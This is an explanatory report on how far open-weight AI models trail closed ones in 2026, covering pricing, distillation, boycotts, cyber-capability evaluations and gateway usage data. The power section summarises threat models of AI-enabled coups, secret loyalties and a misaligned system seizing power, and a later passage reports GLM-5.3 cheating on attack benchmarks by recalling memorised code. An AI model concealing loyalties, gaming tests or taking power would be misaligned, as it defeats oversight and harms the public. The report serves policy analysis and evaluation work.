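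Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until an equally good open-weight model appears, then nothing after that. If the open-weight model appears after eight months, the developer makes a profit of $3 billion. If it appears after four months, the developer loses $1 billion and could then train a cheaper model, look for income elsewhere or stop.

Prices so far only partly support this argument. The clearest recent price cut followed competition from a closed model. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to o3 at a quarter of the price, according to 心怡. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, launched at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. An open-weight developer with a strong model may prefer to charge as much as customers will pay.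 However, Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and scored only three points lower on a general index. Patience argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers can threaten to leave.

Frontier developers were still attracting heavy investment in late 2026. Patience reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. So developers can attract enormous investment even when open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier. This does not refute Ball, whose claim is about the long run,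 and investment might have been even larger without open weights.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* offers the precedent of a company that spent all the revenue from its invention on staying ahead. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue. The essay also considers how AI companies might avoid the same outcome. Google's search engine improved as more people used it, and AI models might too. But much of the data that would improve them is on customers' servers, and contracts often forbid the developer to train on it.

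Economics offers no general answer either. Bostrom gives the traditional argument that companies need some monopoly profit to pay for research, and several reasons they might invest without it. One is that a company can give away one product to sell another. This fits Nvidia, which sells chips, and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, because both benefit when models are cheap. *Open-source communism*, a reply to Ball, also argues that open source has historically behaved differently from ordinary markets.

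If Ball is right that progress at the frontier would slow, society would have more time to build defences, which would lower total risk. Ball regards the slowdown as a drawback, and imagines that eventually only governments would pay for frontier models. That would shift power from companies to states. Neil Chilson, another participant in the exchange, replies that Ball's claim holds only if the speed of model development is the sole measure, and that putting AI to use is also a form of acceleration. But wider use would not give society more time to prepare.

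### Haste and spending on safety

The same pressure on income could make closed developers hurry. In the invented example, a month of extra testing uses up an eighth of the profitable period when the lag is eight months, and a quarter when the lag is four. Ball made this complaint about government delays in a June 2026 essay quoted in Willison (2026): "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which companies recover their costs.

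The calculation assumes that the open-weight developer will catch up on a fixed date. But if that developer has to learn from the closed model's answers, it can't start until the closed model is released. Another month of testing then delays the closed developer's income but doesn't shorten the period in which it profits. The extent to which open weights push closed developers to rush therefore depends partly on how open-weight developers catch up.

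There is good evidence that competition in general limits what companies will do for safety. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy is one example, and its filing is another. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company will bring in outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The filing also describes AI that helps build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. This evidence does not isolate the effect of open-weight models, and Anthropic's closest rivals develop closed models. It is reasonable to think that open weights add some pressure, but the amount is conjecture.

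### Spreading power

Concentration of power is the harm that supporters most hope open weights will reduce. The industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published promises Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Astral Codex Ten describes the difference as one between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Most of the letter's signatories have something to gain, but the argument should still be judged on its merits. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

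The most serious concern about concentration of power is that someone could use AI to seize a state. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that does their work could remove this check. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into widely used systems, and a few people having exclusive access to much stronger AI. One remedy it recommends is sharing capabilities among several independent parties.

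The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that models like Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release in 2026, reduce the number of conspirators that some kinds of coup require. Restricting such a model keeps criminals from using it but leaves a small group with access.

Open weights could help against exclusive access by loosely limiting how far ahead a small group can get. But the group's best model may be one that it uses internally and has never released, and a lead of a few months may be long enough for a coup. Outsiders can also search published weights for secret loyalties, but this doesn't show whether the private version that an army or a ministry runs has them.

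Open weights may increase the risk of AI systems loyal to one leader, because a closed developer can refuse a customer. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a summary of the historian Rutger Bregman's case against OpenAI, says that Anthropic refuses to build mass surveillance and killer drones. A government with a good open-weight model can fine-tune it for surveillance without the developer's permission. Open weights therefore weaken a company's power over governments as well as over its customers, and whether that is good depends on the government.

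Bostrom raises further doubts about spreading power. If everyone has the same software, influence depends on computing power, which existing governments and rich companies hold. Someone with a thousand times as many processors can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Bostrom worries more about a world in which many independent parties hold very powerful technology and attack is easier than defence. Sooner or later, one of them would release something like an engineered organism, by accident or on purpose.

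Bostrom points out that having many AI systems to check one another does not guarantee that any of them stays under human control, and that systems built from the same code may share the same flaw. A shared flaw is a particular concern when thousands of products run on one set of weights.

A comment about *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong gives people who care mainly about losing control of AI a reason to worry about concentration of power too. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with power and cannot easily use people to supervise it, so a misaligned system could easily take power for itself. If so, preventing human coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

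How much open weights spread power depends on how far they lag behind closed models. On a podcast recorded the day OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Interconnects host Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said this work was "totally falling behind the frontier". Ball, the guest, also felt that the gap had widened. Kimi K3 later narrowed it, so their impression was a poor guide even to the following months. Nobody has shown whether a population with models four months old can resist a government or company with newer ones, so both sides are relying on conjecture.

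### Agreeing to slow down

Some people hope that developers could agree to slow down if AI became too dangerous. Bostrom's argument about numbers implies that one team is more likely to go ahead anyway when there are more teams near the frontier. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, there is a 73% chance that three developers all keep it and a 35% chance that ten do.

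The number of parties needed to negotiate a halt to frontier development depends on how many organisations can train a frontier model. Ordinary users of open weights cannot, so downloads do not add parties, but Moonshot AI and Z.ai might be able to. If the leading closed companies stopped and the open-weight developers did not, open models could match the leaders' capabilities within months. Everyone would then have those capabilities, and the leaders would have given up their lead.

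An agreement among the leading developers to slow down might still hold without open-weight developers if the latter progress mainly by learning from the leaders. Once the leaders stopped, the followers would have nothing new to learn from and would slow down too. If the followers can advance on their own, they would also have to sign the agreement. The dispute over how they catch up therefore matters for any slowdown, as well as for users who want independence.

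### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, but avoids much of the work of discovering how to solve the problems. Closed companies restrict this use in their terms of service.

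In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot on social media of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and of using Nvidia chips in Thailand that the US bars from sale to Chinese companies (Stan 2026, *White House*). In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. It is indeed standard, and developers often use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones.

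The two sides disagree more about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between Chinese and US models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Other factors are plausible, since 心怡 points out that the main designs come from published papers, that technical reports describe training methods in growing detail, and that researchers move between companies. Anonymous sources cannot settle the question. Comparing how fast the same developers progress with and without access to the strongest closed models would provide better evidence.

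Distillation can leave users of open-weight models dependent on closed companies for future improvements. A firm that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines does not need Anthropic to keep the model working, but it may need closed companies to keep doing research if it wants a much better open-weight model next year. If distillation is the main source of progress in open-weight models, closed companies could slow that progress by guarding their outputs or keeping their best models to themselves.

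Closed companies also depend on open-weight developers, whose technical reports they can learn from. In turn, closed companies sell access to answers that help these rivals compete with them. If low prices did end investment in frontier training, open-weight models could therefore suffer too, because their developers would have less to learn from.

### Switching as a boycott

Some people want to switch for moral reasons, to stop funding companies they think are building dangerous AI. 0dev's *Reddit post calls for boycotting closed cloud AI* summarizes a post on the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA that called for readers to let their closed subscriptions lapse and support models such as Kimi. Bregman's campaign, from early 2026, targets only OpenAI, whose finances Bregman considers fragile, and invites people to use an equally good alternative. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude still funds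 a frontier developer.

Either kind of boycott can do little through lost revenue alone. If all of the more than 700,000 participants Bregman counted had been paying $20 a month, they would have withheld about $168 million a year, or 0.3% of the roughly $50 billion in annualised revenue that Patience reports for OpenAI in October. Businesses matter far more to revenue. About a fifth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers, as much as 27 million people would have paid over the same period at $20 a month.

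Bregman's better argument is that investors watch subscriber numbers closely, so a visible decline could do more damage than the lost revenue. That could happen to a company that needs to raise funds soon. It is less likely to happen to Anthropic, which still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

Commenters under *Boycott OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, object that a boycott hurts the user more than the company, and that anyone who cares about safety should use the best tools and donate to safety organisations. One claims, without defending the figure, that donating less than a dollar a month would offset a subscription. A commenter under *Cancelling GPT subscription*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that any donation makes up for the harm, because large funders already pay for the most promising safety work. Neither side estimates how much harm a subscription does. The comparison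 also leaves out the many people for whom an open-weight model is good enough, who could switch to one and donate the money they save.

*Idea to reduce investment in large training runs*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, aims instead at the whole market. It suggests writing free software that makes it easy to replace one company's model with another's. Companies that cannot keep their customers have to charge less, and so have less to spend on training. This proposal uses Ball's reasoning to reach the opposite recommendation, and it has the same weakness, because lower prices might lead to hurried releases instead of smaller training runs. It does at least target the main source of pressure on prices, which is customers' ability to leave, since one more person actually leaving adds almost nothing to that pressure.

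## Capability measurements: how far open-weight models trail

Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed frontier models. Much of that spread comes from how researchers measure the lag. Its size matters to customers, who can leave a closed model only if another model does their work well enough, and to defenders, who can use the lag to prepare before open-weight models catch up.

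### How to compute a lag

The simplest method compares models' scores on the same tests. An open-weight model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. Across 23 models that were each the best open-weight model at release, the lag ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

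When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on the same index, nine points higher. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached GLM-5.2's score, not how long open-weight models will need to gain those nine points. If closed models gain one point a month and then ten points in a single month, and open-weight models follow exactly four months behind, the lag stays at four months, but the gap in scores grows from four points to 13 after the jump.

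The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is shortest when a new open-weight model comes out, then grows each day until a better one appears. The release date can also be ambiguous. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Counting from the announcement makes the lag two weeks shorter, although nobody could download the model yet.

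### Lags in general capability

The research institute Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on each day of a period, then takes the average. It uses its own Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. To test significance, it repeatedly draws random samples from its benchmark results and recalculates the scores. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

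In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months and about seven points. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it estimated four months and eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The choice of test affects the lag more than that one-month increase does. The 5% rule is generous to open-weight models, and if they had to score strictly higher than the closed model, the 2026 lag would be six months.

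Kimi K2.6 shows how the stricter count works. It was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it was released. If no better open-weight model had appeared by 28 May, the lag would have grown to more than six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, three days after Kimi K2.6.

Converting points into time gives another check. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap equals about seven months, much closer to the strict result than to the headline figure of four months. On 1 September 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Mozilla counted a gap of five points, or a little over four months at the same pace.

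*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different benchmarks for each, rather than one set for all years, because developers eventually master any set and its scores stop distinguishing models. Each era begins with a breakthrough that puts a closed developer ahead, and others then work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took about eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

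Cloutier and colleagues conclude from this that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are few to base a trend on, and the latest figure depends on which closed model they treat as the first. Their description of cycles is more useful. If closed developers move ahead in jumps, an average lag will understate how far open-weight models trail just after a jump and overstate it just before the next one.

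### The AI Security Institute's study of cyber capability

The most detailed public study covers cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It compared closed models with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered the candidates for the most capable open-weight model in this area.

The institute began with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a piece of compiled software does. It rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as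 Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other main test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even when it was released.

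The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill to attack the next machine or because it fails to follow a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, and setting off an alert has no consequences for the attacker. The study covers only cyber capability, so its result may not hold for biology or office work. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full capability, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

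The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber capability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, and its overall capability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2.

| What the test measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
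| General index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Work by AI agents (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| 32-step network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

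### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already completed it, the best of them in seven of ten runs.

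Kimi K3 also made progress at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. On a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. These results are preliminary, and one success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

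The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, and GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in that suite. Kimi K3 had no verified successes on a harder set.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry (16 October 2026), ranks it as the top open-weight model on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Its score matched the closed frontier's from six to seven months earlier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) instead compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, and finds that both models can build complete, working exploits without human help. By that comparison, open-weight models trailed by less than five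 months.

The two findings do not necessarily conflict. A lag of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 can therefore have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview and still be less good at it. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also found a large advance. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress beginning with GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

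All these estimates are based on GLM-5.3 or earlier open-weight models, so they do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has since narrowed the gap or whether Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have widened it.

### Where closed models still lead

The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open-weight models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. At any one time, closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long. Mozilla put the horizon of Opus 4.6, a closed model, at roughly 12 hours, so an open-weight model at that time would have a horizon of about seven hours.

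Mozilla concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails half of its 12-hour tasks and completes some longer ones. The fit also gives the horizon a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. The trends are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly if open-weight developers advance partly through distillation, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers has less to learn as it gets closer to that model's ability.

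The gap varies greatly by task. Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website code in which developers vote without knowing which model wrote what. It scored 88.3 on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 81.2 on a test of resolving real software problems, against 86.6 for Fable 5. Mozilla points out that the models' developers ran most of these tests themselves.

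Closed models have a clearer lead in professional office work and in handling very long documents. On a benchmark of expert knowledge work, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts hidden in texts of a million tokens, while DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. Open-weight models also trail by more in reasoning about pictures than on the general index. They were about seven months behind on a test about assembling IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

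CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for schools (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software faults (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
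| Hacking challenges (public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

Every model scores over 97% on the mathematics test, so their near-equal scores there are weak evidence that they are equally capable. GLM-5.2 falls furthest behind on the private software test, where two of the closed models score almost twice as high.

### What distorts the figures

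Developers can train a model on problems very similar to those in a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers train harder for the public ones. GLM-5.2 is a likely example. Z.ai placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test.

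Models can also remember test material without any such intention. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs, code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and its effect on the lag between them is unclear.

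Unreleased closed models make the lag look shorter than it is. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, GPT-4 was ready 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Fable. Measuring from the end of training instead of Fable's release would add almost four months to the lag, minus any time the open-weight developer took to release its own model after training. The difference matters more for concentration of power than for customers, who cannot use a closed model before its release.

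Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out a model's full ability, has the opposite effect. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without it. An attacker who adapts an open-weight model to one kind of task may therefore get more out of it than a tester who runs it unmodified. The institutes also tested closed models without some of the safeguards that apply to the public, so in cyber work the gap between what ordinary users can do with each kind of model is probably smaller than the measured gap.

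Jumps in frontier capability are the hardest problem in predicting the lag. AISI saw some of its largest increases in cyber capability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out two months later, but the four-month figure comes from matching it with Opus 4.6, which predates the jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat such advances. The result also does not predict whether they will repeat later ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A lag measured by matching an open-weight model with an earlier closed model does not reflect newer closed models until open-weight models have had time to catch up with them.

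### What the lag means for someone choosing a substitute

An open-weight model can probably now do a task that a closed model did well a year ago. When closed models have only just become able to do a task, users may have to wait four to seven months for an open-weight model that can do it, or longer if the task depends on very long documents.

Open-weight models are often cheaper for the same result. At the developers' list prices, a full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Because models progress different distances in runs of equal length, AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts,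 so its actual costs may have differed.

Prices change quickly. According to Mozilla, the price of the cheapest GPT-4-level model fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months. But in August 2026, after AISI's study, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Even if the whole cost of a network run had risen by a factor of 4.6, it would have been only about $5.50.

A low price per task saves less if the model fails more often and a person has to check its work. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 90% of attempts and an open-weight model in 60%. At AISI's prices of $15.17 for the closed model and $6.12 for the open-weight one, each success costs $16.86 and $10.20 respectively. If checking each attempt takes another $20 of someone's time, the costs rise to $39.08 and $43.53, making the closed model cheaper. Open-weight models save the most on work that is easy or can be checked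 automatically.

Hardware limits the choice further. In Mozilla's comparison, the best models that fit on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the general index, and those that fit on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. So a user who wants full independence may face a lag much longer than four months. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on consumer graphics processors match the frontier within a year.

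Since the gap varies so much between tasks, testing models on a sample of the user's own work is a better guide than any index. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of benchmarks.

### What it means for a defender

A user who overestimates an open-weight model can switch back to their previous model, but a defender who expects seven months to prepare and gets only four may have no protection when attackers gain the new ability. Planning for the short end of the range is therefore prudent. Attackers can also keep trying, so Kimi K3's low success rate on the simulated attack offers little protection.

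The lag starts when a closed model gains an ability, but defenders can use that model only if its developer gives them access. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, according to Fasano and colleagues. Everyone else had to rely on general precautions and the fixes from the programme. By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, were urging organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, inferred that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. The later tests of Kimi K3 suggest that restricted models still had a real but short lead that summer.

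Finding and fixing a flaw early does not protect users until they receive the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords from a user who loaded a malicious web page. A head start of several months helps little against this kind of attack unless Mozilla also delivers fixes sooner after publishing them.

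## Usage and survey data: how far users have switched

Nobody has a complete count of how many users have switched from closed to open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own machines leaves no public record, and closed developers publish little about what their customers do. The best data come from gateways, services that pass customers' requests to many different models through a single connection. Gateway customers can often change models by editing one line of code. They are probably readier to switch than most users, so gateway data are likely to overstate open-weight use in the whole market. The data also leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

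### Three gateways

OpenRouter sells developers and companies access to hundreds of models. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

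Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a gateway to AI models for software that customers already use. Open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). But they received only 14% of spending in August, while Anthropic alone received 64% (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). In October, heise online (2026) reported that the token share had passed 70%.

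Vercel's figures have limitations. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) explains that the company values every request at the list price, regardless of what the customer paid. It also counts only four open-weight developers that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so it misses some open-weight use. Vercel also revises past months, and changed April's share from 11% to 13%. A small share of customers can account for a large share of tokens. In June, open-weight models ran 29% of tokens, but only about one in eight enterprise customers had one in production.

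The third gateway belongs to Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*). These figures cover only the models that Databricks hosts itself, which include closed models such as Claude and GPT and open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and GLM through Databricks would therefore appear to use open-weight models for a larger share of its tokens than it does.

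### Surveys of developers and companies

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData asked developers which kinds of model they use. Half used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. The survey counts developers rather than usage, so someone who runs a small model at weekends counts as much as someone whose product sends millions of requests a day. Mozilla campaigns for open source. Developers are also more likely than office workers to try a model they have to set up themselves.

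In *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026) estimates that open-source models account for 4% of companies' AI spending and 19% of their AI usage, up from 11% of usage a year earlier. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

| Source | Whose use | Open-weight share of use | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Developers and companies on one gateway | 31% to 78% of tokens, December 2025 to November 2026 | Just over a quarter |
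| Vercel | Live applications on one gateway | 7% to 56% of tokens, December 2025 to August 2026 | 14% |
| Databricks | Large companies, models hosted by Databricks | 7.3% to 30.9% of tokens, July to November 2026 | No figure |
| Menlo Ventures | Companies | 11% to 19% of usage, 2025 to 2026 | 4% |
| Mozilla and SlashData | Developers | 79% of respondents, including the 50% who use both | No figure |

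Every source with figures for two dates shows a rise, but the latest shares of use range from 19% to 78%. Menlo's figure is probably more representative of companies in general, because it is not limited to one gateway's customers.

### Why tokens and money give different pictures

Open-weight models are cheap partly because many companies can compete to run the same one. In late 2025, sixteen providers on OpenRouter offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5 (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). OpenRouter's November 2026 figures imply that a token from a closed model cost on average about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

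Suppose closed models cost $5 per million tokens and open-weight models cost $0.50. Two firms each buy 100 million closed tokens a month, for $500. Firm A moves 60 million of those tokens to an open-weight model. Firm B keeps all its closed usage and also buys 150 million open-weight tokens for new uses that were too expensive before.

| | Closed tokens | Open-weight tokens | Paid for closed | Paid for open-weight | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
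|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 million | 60 million | $200 | $30 | 60% | 13% |
| Firm B | 100 million | 150 million | $500 | $75 | 60% | 13% |

Both firms' shares are close to Vercel's for August, but the closed developer has lost 60% of its income from Firm A and nothing from Firm B. Shares of tokens and spending, even together, don't show whether a customer replaced a closed model or added an open-weight model alongside it.

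Tokens are also a poor measure of work. On OpenRouter, the share of tokens from AI agents rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026. OpenRouter found that agents made only 21% of requests that November. An agent resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at every step, so its average request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's. A model's share of tokens therefore depends heavily on how much agents use it, and much of that share is the same text being reread.

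Spending data has the opposite bias, since it gives the most weight to expensive models. A user who has moved nine-tenths of their work to a model that costs a tenth as much still spends more than half of their budget on the closed one. The number of tasks a user could not do without a closed model would be a more useful measure of dependence, but no dataset tracks it.

### Which tasks move and which stay

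The telecoms company AT&T increased its use of AI from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to more than 45 billion in 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. AT&T estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to ten months, so it looks for uses of closed models that are more than a year old and tries to move them to open models, sometimes adjusting the prompt. These uses account for about a quarter of its tokens. The company also found seven tasks, mostly sorting things into fixed categories, that conventional machine learning could do without a language model.

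AT&T expected to send 25–40% of its tokens to open models in 2026 and aims for 65–70%. Its costs have stayed roughly flat, which implies that its average cost per token fell by about 82%. In *The Tokenomics Equation*, Markus (2026), AT&T's chief data and AI officer, writes that only a small percentage of the company's tasks need the most advanced models. Software scores each request for speed, cost and expected quality, then picks a model.

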